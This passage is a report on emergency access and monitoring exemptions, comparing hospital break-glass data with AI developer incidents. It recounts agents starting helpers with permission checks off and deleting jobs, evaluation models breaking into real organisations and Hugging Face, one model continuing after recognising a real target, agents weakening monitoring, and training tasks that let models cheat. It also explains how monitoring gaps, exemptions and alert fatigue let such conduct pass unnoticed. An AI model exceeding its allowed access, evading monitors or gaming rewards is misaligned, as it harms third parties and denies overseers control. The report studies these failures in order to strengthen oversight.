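The reasons users gave suggest that many weren't snooping. In 40% of the openings, users picked the ready-made reason that they needed the report urgently, and in 27% that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. In the remaining third they wrote their own reason, and in about half of those cases they wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. One user gave essentially that reason 124 times in four years. If a doctor has to break the glass to read the result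 of a test she ordered, the access rule probably needs changing.

In Australia's national health record system, My Health Record, emergency use was rare but mostly mistaken. Patients can restrict access to their records with a code, and clinicians may override the restriction to deal with a serious threat to health or safety. The national audit office (ANAO) reported in 2019 that monthly overrides had risen from 80 to 205 in eight months, though they were still only about 0.1% of all accesses. Only 8.2% of the overrides involved a record with any restrictions, and in the rest staff did not need the override.

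The Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, asked for an explanation of every use. Some healthcare providers never answered, and some answers pointed to possible breaches of the law, but ANAO found that nobody had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator. In its *Implementation scope for ANAO recommendations* (2020), the agency acknowledged that it had taken no additional steps over possible privacy breaches from incorrect use.

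By 2022 the emergency function was being used 6,557 times a year, or about 546 times a month. OAIC, the privacy regulator, surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used it that year, and 272 replied. Of those that answered the question, 65% said they hadn't used it. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. More than 63% selected no reason that matched the emergency provision, partly because so many didn't know they had used the function. Only 5% gave nothing but unlawful reasons, because the law also allows some access outside emergencies, such as when the patient consents. The most common reason, chosen by 95 respondents, was a serious threat to a patient whose consent was impracticable to get, while 65 said the patient had consented. OAIC warned that poor oversight might hide further misuse.

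Exceptions also become routine when they are convenient or the rules are unclear. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of automated medicine cabinets, links nurses' non-urgent overrides, which skip the pharmacist's check, to confusion about what the rules permit, queues at the cabinet and late prescriptions. More warnings wouldn't fix any of these. Røstad's *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) concludes that hospitals should fit access rules to how staff actually provide care. In Porto, giving doctors ordinary access to the results of tests they had ordered would have removed at least 525 of the 3,071 openings.

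### How much a review catches

Suppose an organisation uses emergency access 2,000 times a month, and 4 of those uses are abusive. Reviewers check a random 10% of uses and have an 80% chance of recognising an abusive one. Each abusive use then has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% chance of detection, so the reviewers can expect to catch 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 cases a month. The chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.92^4, or about 28%. In most months they will find no abuse, and they may wrongly conclude that none occurred.

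| Monthly review | Expected catches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10%, reviewers recognise 80% of abuse | 0.32 | 28% |
| Random 10%, reviewers recognise 20% | 0.08 | 8% |
| Targeted 10% that includes half of the abuse, reviewers recognise 80% | 1.6 | 87% |
| All 2,000, reviewers recognise 80% | 3.2 | 99.8% |

The second row shows what an organisation might get if most users choose "urgent" from a menu, since a reviewer can't easily tell a false emergency from a real one. Reviewers also need to know what to look for. IMY, Sweden's privacy regulator, considers log checks ineffective unless the care provider has told its reviewers what may count as unauthorised access.

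The last row would take a lot of reviewer time. At fifteen minutes each, 200 reviews take 50 hours a month and 2,000 take 500. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation study, found that a complete audit would be unfeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. Reviewers will also suspect innocent people. If they wrongly suspect 2% of the legitimate openings in a random 10% sample, they will produce about four false suspicions and 0.32 real catches a month, so roughly one suspicion in thirteen will be correct.

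A better option is to reduce the number of openings. If the organisation gives people ordinary permission for the 1,800 most routine ones, the same 50 hours cover all 200 that remain, and the expected catch rises tenfold. This assumes that the four abusive openings are still among the 200. If the new permissions are so broad that abusers no longer need emergency access, the abuse continues but no longer appears in the emergency log.

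### Deterring people and deterring AI systems

Review doesn't need to catch most abuse to be useful, because it also deters abuse. If the chance of detection is 8%, a nurse tempted to read a neighbour's record has reason not to if she would lose more than 12.5 times as much by being fired as she would gain by looking. That is probably the case for most people who are only curious, but it may not be for an engineer whom a foreign government has offered a fortune for a model's weights. Still, an AI developer's staff have jobs and reputations to lose, so deterrence carries over fairly well from hospitals to AI developers.

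Reviewing emergency access afterwards works much less well when an AI system opened it. A developer can retrain a misbehaving model or shut it down, but that prospect may not affect the model's choices the way the threat of dismissal affects an employee's. The model's choices may not depend on what happens after its task ends, or may not take the risk into account at all.

Review does have one advantage with AI. If reviewers catch one copy of a model abusing emergency access, the company can withdraw the access from every copy, whereas dismissing one nurse doesn't affect the others. But at an 8% detection rate, the first abuse that reviewers catch will be, on average, the twelfth or thirteenth. A group of agents might abuse the access that many times within an hour, long before the monthly review. So it seems sensible to let an agent report an emergency but not open the access itself.

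Later review also can't undo an irreversible act, whoever commits it. Hospitals accept the risk that a colleague will snoop on a patient's diagnosis, because a doctor who can't see the patient's allergies may kill him. At an AI developer, delay more often wastes some computing time, while misused access could lead to a stolen model or an agent loose on the internet. Emergency access there should therefore exclude exporting model weights, erasing logs and releasing an agent from its test environment, since these actions can wait for a second person's approval, even at night.

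### Which AI emergencies need access and which need a stop

Many AI emergencies don't require anyone to gain new powers. Brucker and Petritsch briefly describe emergencies in which people should lose rights instead. They define a second set of policies, stricter than the ordinary one:

Ldeny = { *p* : *p* ⊑ *p*reg and *p* ≠ *p*reg }.

When such a policy is active, the software allows an action only if the ordinary policy permits it and no active emergency policy forbids it. This could be used to stop an AI agent quickly. A mistaken stop usually does little harm, so acting first and reviewing later is much better suited to stopping an agent than to granting extra access.

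| Emergency | Fast stop | Fast access that people still need |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes files or leaves its test environment | End the task and withdraw the agent's credentials | Usually none |
| A runaway job fills the company's storage | End the job | Perhaps permission to clear scratch files |
| The monitor fails | Pause the agents it watches | Access to repair and restart the monitor |
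| An attack is in progress | Cut off the affected accounts and machines | Access to logs, network settings and credentials |
| The login service fails | None, unless agents depend on it | An emergency administrator account |

During a monitor outage, a company can easily grant an engineer too much access. The engineer needs access to the monitor's servers and settings, but not permission to run agents while the monitor is down. If the agents stay paused until it works again, a slow repair costs money but does little other harm. Some agents may be doing work that can't safely pause, such as keeping a customer's service running. For those, the company could prepare a narrow level of emergency access in advance, which lets a named agent take a few reversible actions for an hour while a person watches.

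An attack in progress is the strongest case for fast access. The attacker may control the normal administrator accounts, and waiting for an approver gives him time to copy more data. Even then, the defenders mainly need to shut off access by revoking credentials and disconnecting machines. A separate stop command can do this, so they need the sealed account only if that command fails.

The hardest case is an attack that also takes down the monitor, especially if the company uses agents to defend its network. Pausing those agents helps the attacker, but letting them run leaves unmonitored agents with privileged accounts when their instructions are most likely to have been tampered with. If the company hasn't decided beforehand which defensive agents may keep running, whoever opens the safe will have to decide.

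## Exemptions that leave people or workloads outside monitoring

A standing exemption can go wrong for months before anyone looks at it, because nothing signals that it is in use. The people it covers do their ordinary work, sometimes without knowing that they are exempt, and no monitor raises an alarm. By contrast, an engineer who opens a sealed emergency account knows that she is doing it, and the security team gets an alert.

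### How exemptions accumulate and spread

Suppose that staff at an AI developer get 20 exemptions a month and need each one for two weeks, so about 10 are needed at any time. If exemptions end only when someone notices and removes them, and staff remove 5% of them each month, the average exemption lasts 20 months. The number in force reaches about 184 after a year and eventually levels off at 20 × 20 = 400, of which about 390 are obsolete. If the software ended each exemption after two weeks, about 10 would be in force. Old exemptions can build up this way without unusual carelessness, because hardly anyone gains by removing them.

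Exemptions also spread to more people. The setting behind an exemption often names a team, a project or a type of traffic, and anyone who later joins that group becomes exempt without anyone deciding they should be. Exemptions spread faster among agents. If an exempt agent starts three helpers, and each of those starts three more, 13 agents are running under an exemption granted to one.

An exemption may also switch off the record of its own use. A monitor can block an action, record a flag for reviewers and keep a transcript of the work. False alarms are a reason to stop the blocking, but hardly ever a reason to stop recording flags or keeping transcripts. If one setting controls all three, the company can't find out later whether the exemption did any harm. Its misuse statistics may even improve, because exempt work produces no flags.

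Exemptions can also start with AI agents. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened monitoring without any human deciding that they should.

### Eleven months without biological safeguards

Anthropic's contractor case had most of these faults. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web, citing the August 2026 Risk Report, reported that until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

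The cause was a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also kept the system from recording the classifiers' flags or sending them to reviewers. An exemption that may have been reasonable for employees covered tens of thousands of contractors whom outside vendors had vetted. Anthropic concluded that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers in its threat model. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

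Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent in those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes.

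The red-teaming transcripts probably deserved a closer look. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and gave a red-teaming role as the example. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job. If five of the 378 transcripts had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. Reading all 378 at ten minutes each would have taken about 63 hours.

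Part of Anthropic's argument that the gap did no harm is that most conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasons that real help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. But 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, so many contractors had long access even if each conversation was brief. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that a single conversation is harmless, because someone trying to build a weapon may be stuck on only one or two problems that a model could solve. No harm probably resulted, but I put more weight on how few people attempt such weapons than on how short the conversations were.

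Nobody seems to have listed the platforms as places to check. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not consider them as a possible source of risk, although the gap had existed for nine months.

Through the same platforms, a few contractors obtained an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model directly, and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Because the classifiers were missing from the route itself, anyone who found a way in was exempt too. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. Mowshowitz thought the likeliest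 serious misuse was distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers.

### The employee whose agents left no record

In another case from the same Risk Report, Anthropic had no transcripts to review. As ai.rud.is recounts it, an employee whose AI use was outside both logging and automated offline monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started its helpers with permission checks turned off, and the helpers were also outside monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic learned about the agents.

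Two exemptions combined here, one for the employee and one in the old instructions. Either alone would probably have been less serious, because monitoring would have left a record and permission checks might have required the agent to ask before deleting anything.

Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, but the company can't confirm it, because a mistake and sabotage would have left the same evidence, a list of missing jobs.

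Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping permission checks. When it published the Risk Report, its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. Two weeks later it said it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. It also has a larger goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", of logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It plans to reach this goal before its models can double the pace of AI progress, but Mowshowitz judges that it is not close to doing so.

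Monitoring can be incomplete without exempting anyone. Anthropic's offline monitors read some kinds of internal traffic in full and only small samples of others, and they skip some uses that the company still logs. Sampling leaves every user some chance of review, and logs let investigators check work that no monitor read, but the employee's agents were neither sampled nor logged.

### Testing models without their safeguards

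Evaluators remove safeguards to measure what a model can do without them. A developer needs to know this to judge how strong the safeguards must be and what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when models under this exemption ran in a faulty test environment. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. The prompt told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose environment they were using.

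In six runs, models got into the systems of three real organisations. Four of the runs hit the same company, where the models obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic concluded that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all this. It also wrote that running without them is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Neither company had checked carefully enough that the evaluation met this condition for the exemption.

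The models' safety training was the main protection left, and it worked unevenly. The newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The oldest recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it was also describing two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

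Transcripts of the earliest incidents had existed since April, but Anthropic began searching its transcripts only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and reached the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations that day and by the next day had found the three incidents among 141,006 runs. Before the search, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. With six bad runs, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a sample of about 11% is needed to raise that chance to 50%.

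In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could affirm there were no other incidents. The question was fair, because a much larger scan, of 481 million transcripts, led to a count of four cases.

Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These include isolating the tests from the internet, running a check before each evaluation and using a monitor that ends out-of-scope runs, which together replace some of the protection that the exemption removes. Before a series of runs, testers should have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it gets out. They should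 also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents given impossible tasks tend to search outside the challenge for one.

Another practice directly addresses the July misunderstanding. Each prompt should list the allowed targets and actions, and should state limits as instructions, such as not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet. An instruction still applies when the barrier is missing, whereas a claim about the environment can turn out to be false, and a model that detects this may draw its own conclusions.

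The testing practices allow an exception for evaluations that need internet access. In those cases, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its declared scope. Anthropic follows the practices internally too, but it still relies on outside testers to keep their commitment in environments they run themselves. At the end of August, companies using Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards, were not yet under equivalent rules, though Anthropic was preparing some.

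### Exemptions for vetted customers

Some customers need exemptions because their legitimate work resembles what the classifiers block. A vaccine laboratory asks about dangerous viruses, and a security firm asks how to break into a network.

Anthropic set a demanding standard for such cases in 2025. In May of that year it activated its ASL-3 protections, which it requires for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force allowed reduced safeguards for "trusted users" if Anthropic set criteria for granting them and showed that other controls gave equivalent assurance. The policy suggested some combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response plans. Under this standard, the other controls must make misuse by an exempt user about as unlikely as the classifiers would have. The contractor gap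 also opened in May 2025. Nobody had approved the contractors as trusted users, but they were in effect exempt, with weak vetting and no working monitor.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, describes a narrower kind of exemption for life scientists. Institutions apply with details of their intended use and security controls, which OpenAI assesses before granting access. Approved customers get a less restricted model that lifts the outer restrictions, where most false alarms occur, but the system still blocks content related to making weapons. Anthropic's arrangement for cybersecurity instead divides customers by model. According to ai.rud.is, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but the public gets Fable 5 with broader classifiers, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software.

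Vetting usually assesses an organisation once, but the exemption then covers many people for a long time. Suppose a developer exempts 200 organisations with 50 users each, and each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the access or having their account stolen. The chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Exempting only five named people at each organisation reduces it to about 10%, even if the vetting is no better.

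Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or key against that customer's own systems, and it caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. This is one reason it is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Some customers have had agreements under which Anthropic retains no data. Such an agreement is an exemption from record-keeping, and it seems unwise to give one to an account that is also exempt from blocking.

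An outsider might also hijack an exempt customer's agent by planting instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would give anyone meaningful help with a biological weapon. One of its arguments is that anyone who could reliably hijack agents would already be doing so to get free computing, and no significant operation of that kind is known to have succeeded. This is decent evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence about an attacker who needs only one exempt agent for a short time, because stealing computing is profitable only if the thief hijacks many agents.

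A developer can also reduce the demand for exemptions by making the rule more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company redrew the boundary between allowed and forbidden content, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. The new version triggers on many fewer harmless questions, but generally still triggers on harmful content and on research that could be used for a weapon. A mistake in the new boundary affects more people than a mistake in vetting one customer, because the boundary applies to every user.

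### FTX and its exemption for Alameda

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, is an extreme case of an exemption whose approver also benefited from it. FTX let customers trade with borrowed money. When a customer's losses came too close to the value of their collateral, FTX's software automatically sold the customer's positions so that other customers wouldn't bear the loss.

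One FTX customer, Alameda Research, was a trading firm that the exchange's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had co-founded and mostly owned. According to a complaint the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed in December 2022, FTX executives built features into the exchange's code at his direction that gave Alameda an essentially unlimited line of credit and exempted it from automatic liquidation. John J. Ray III, who ran FTX in bankruptcy, told the court in his first declaration that the liquidation exemption had been secret.

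At Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, his co-founder Gary Wang testified that FTX's code let Alameda's balance go below zero, and that Alameda's credit limit eventually reached $65 billion. When FTX failed, it owed customers about $8 billion it didn't have. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

An exchange can have a good reason to treat a very large trader differently. Bankman-Fried testified that he had worried the software would liquidate Alameda by mistake, which could have damaged the whole exchange. That risk might justify an alert and a short delay while somebody checks the figures, but not a permanent exemption with almost no limit for a firm he owned.

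Anthropic's cases were lapses that it disclosed itself, so they are only partly comparable to a fraud. In both, though, outsiders could learn little from studying the rule alone. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in its complaint that Bankman-Fried promoted FTX's automated risk controls to investors without disclosing Alameda's special treatment. The controls may have worked as he described for every other customer. Likewise, someone who assesses an AI developer's monitor could measure its detection rate correctly and still badly misjudge the company's safety, unless they also ask which accounts the monitor skips.

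### Rules for standing exemptions

A company can answer that question only if it keeps a register of its exemptions. For the engineer who wanted to run her agent over the weekend without the blocking monitor, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suspended | Blocking by the live monitor |
| Still on | Flags, transcripts, offline monitor, stop command |
| Covers | One named agent, and none of its helpers |
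| Reason | A false alarm could halt the job until Monday |
| Condition | The agent can write only to scratch files; a colleague tested this on Friday |
| Owner | The engineer's team lead |
| Ends | Monday at 09:00, automatically |

The register should also show how many people and agents each exemption covers, and alert its owner when the number grows. Someone would then have noticed when an internal-use setting suddenly applied to thousands of outsiders. But a register that staff fill in by hand lists only the exemptions they recognize as exemptions, so it would probably have omitted the contractor platforms. The company has to build the list from the live settings and ask for an explanation of anything it can't match to an approval.

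Every exemption needs an owner who answers for it and can end it. The owner should be a named person rather than a team, and preferably not the requester. If the owner leaves the company, the exemption should lapse unless someone else takes over as owner.

The software should enforce the expiry date. Long-running needs, such as a vaccine laboratory's, call for renewal rather than a distant end date, and the owner should have to show that people still use the exemption. People can end up approving renewals without much thought, especially if hundreds fall due together, but even those renewals at least record a recent name and date. The owner should get a warning some days before expiry, so that an exemption doesn't end in the middle of work that can't safely stop.

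Helpers that an exempt agent starts should run under ordinary monitoring unless the approver has exempted them too. This is easier if agents have their own identities. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, describes single-purpose agents that have only the access their job requires and no human identity attached. An exemption for an employee then doesn't cover such an agent, and the company can withdraw the agent's access without locking out a person. The guide cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations take 67 days on average to contain an insider incident, and argues that responses measured in days are too slow for agents. Under this rule, a false alarm on one helper may hold up the whole job. An engineer who can't accept that delay should say in her request how many exempt helpers she needs.

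Logging should stay on when blocking is off. The cases at Anthropic differed greatly in what the company could find out afterwards:

| Case | Flags | Transcripts | What Anthropic could establish later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Not recorded | Kept | What people had asked, after a search of eleven months of messages |
| Employee's agents | None | None | That jobs had disappeared |
| July tests | From automated review of a sample | Kept | What each model did and much of its stated reasoning |

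Some users will object to the logs because they contain trade secrets or private conversations. A company can address much of this objection by limiting who can read the logs and deleting them after a fixed period. If a user still can't accept logging, it is safer to refuse the exemption and leave the blocking on.

Developers can also test whether these rules work. Each day, a program could send a harmless request designed to trigger the classifiers through every route to a model, exempt or not. The system should block the request on ordinary routes and at least record a flag on exempt ones. Such a test would have failed on the contractor platforms on the first day. If the flag is missing on an exempt route, the system should automatically suspend the exemption until someone has repaired the logging.

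## Overriding alarms and approving requests at high volume

A monitored agent, unlike an exempt one, may set off hundreds of alarms, most of them false, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one. People who do this for long tend to approve nearly everything, even if they are careful and mean well.

### Why dismissing every flag is usually right

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a week, and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the rest, which makes 9 correct flags and about 500 false ones. Only 1.8% of the flags are correct, so a reviewer who dismisses all of them unread is right 98% of the time.

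She may score better than a colleague who reads every flag. Suppose he recognises 80% of the real ones and mistakenly upholds 5% of the false ones. He is right about 95% of the time. He stops seven harmful actions, but he also halts about 25 harmless ones, and their owners complain. A company that judges its reviewers by accuracy or by complaints would prefer her, even though she reads nothing.

Reviewers also get little feedback that would correct the habit. A run of 50 flags has a 41% chance of containing no real alarm, and a reviewer who lets a harmful action through may never learn that it was harmful.

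Reducing false alarms helps much more than making the monitor more sensitive:

| Share of harmless actions flagged | Total flags | Flags that are real | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 509 | 1.8% | 42 hours |
| 0.5% | 59 | 15% | 5 hours |
| 0.05% | 14 | 64% | Just over 1 hour |

If the monitor caught all ten harmful actions but still flagged 5% of the harmless ones, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

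### Evidence from hospitals and experiments

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. These overrides are the standard example of alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings that are usually wrong.

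A high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, because many alerts should be overridden. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. They judged 92% of overrides appropriate for allergy warnings but only 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function, although clinicians overrode both types more than three-quarters of the time. An AI developer that tracks only its overall dismissal rate could similarly miss a type of alarm that staff routinely dismiss but shouldn't.

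People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. The volunteers were trying to find the tools, so lack of motivation isn't the only cause.

Automation bias is a related problem, in which people trust a computer's judgment over other evidence in front of them. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave advice that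 the gauges showed was wrong, students with the aid followed it 65% of the time.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms shown with a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group classified 80% and 20% correctly.

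Alert fatigue and automation bias can affect the same reviewer. She dismisses the monitor's flags because most are false, but also assumes that anything it didn't flag is fine. In the example above, she would then miss the nine harmful actions that the monitor flagged and the one it didn't.

### How people approve a coding agent's requests

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier figure was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are reviewing carelessly, because most of the commands are routine. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

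Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

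The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also testing its own product shortly before making automated review the default. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

People scrutinize some of the agent's requests more than others. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are surely about quality or taste rather than safety, but they show that people read plans. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and comes up rarely, whereas a permission prompt may be a line of code that appears after dozens of other prompts that day.

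Many users eventually stop the permission requests. Some allowed any command outright, and another 43% had written standing rules that Anthropic considers practically as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic study from early 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that people with at least 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time and also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. One interpretation is that experienced users watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which may be a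 better use of their attention.

The study can't show that this is safer. Users who stay for 750 sessions are probably those who trusted the agent from the start. The study's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also notes that manual approval was then the default, so some of the increase may come from people who always wanted more independence and took a while to change the setting. Users can also interrupt only the actions they notice in time.

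### The alarms before the Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated several genuine warnings about its agents and twice let the work continue. The agents later broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. As is usual in such tests, it had turned off the classifiers that block hacking. It also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. By then these monitors covered most of the company's internal coding agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they didn't run on these evaluations.

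Months before the incident, two employees emailed executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

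In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a shared server as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found agents using the message board and trying to get further into the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

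The agents kept going until their traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that an intruder had administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or appreciate its significance, although other staff had seen it in May and June. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on a rebuilt server on 7 July.

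Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate and stop the ExploitGym runs. The next day, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. This was a week after the breach, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

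Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June was one it failed to act on. The monitor worked, and the responders understood much of what they saw, so a more accurate monitor wouldn't have changed the outcome that day. Their advice amounted to overriding a correct alarm. A likely reason is that activity in a hacking test is meant to look like hacking, so nearly every alarm it sets off has an innocent explanation. The test could have explained this alarm too, except that the agents were attacking the company's own infrastructure rather than the test's target.

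The restart on 7 July seems the worse decision, because by then the responders had found that someone had taken over a server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. The July repairs fit that view, since staff closed the holes they knew about and let the same models try again. If they had asked why the agents were attacking the server at all, the repairs would have looked like a poor reason to restart, because agents that had found one unknown flaw were likely to look for another.

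### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, who can end the experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page, and writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

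Under the 30-minute rule, a run should continue after an alarm only if someone can show that the alarm is false. In June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Responders couldn't have shown that the 27 June alarm was false, because it was real. The rule would have called for a pause, but only if OpenAI had classified that alert as one of the most severe.

Such a rule is practical only if false alarms are fairly rare. If 1.8% of alerts are real, pausing for every one is worthwhile when the harm prevented by pausing for a real alert is more than about 56 times the harm a pause causes. At 15%, it need only be about 6.5 times as great. Evaluations easily meet either condition, because a pause wastes some computing time and perhaps a day of work, while the July intrusion led OpenAI to delay its frontier training runs. It is less clear that pausing for every alert is worthwhile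 for an agent that keeps a customer's service running.

Thirty minutes would probably have been fast enough in July, since the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first commands on a Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters. OpenAI expects such margins to shrink and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company has improved its monitors with hindsight. Earlier detection would have helped only if the people on call had then stopped the run, and the June alert had already reached them two weeks before the breach.

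### Flags on training environments

Reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed alarms they should have acted on. The alarms were about training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards. If a task has a flaw that lets the model cheat, training may teach it to cheat. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on each environment the automated monitors flagged, and problems arose faster than staff could fix them.

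In April Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also rebuilt the review process, but these efforts did not prevent every wrong dismissal.

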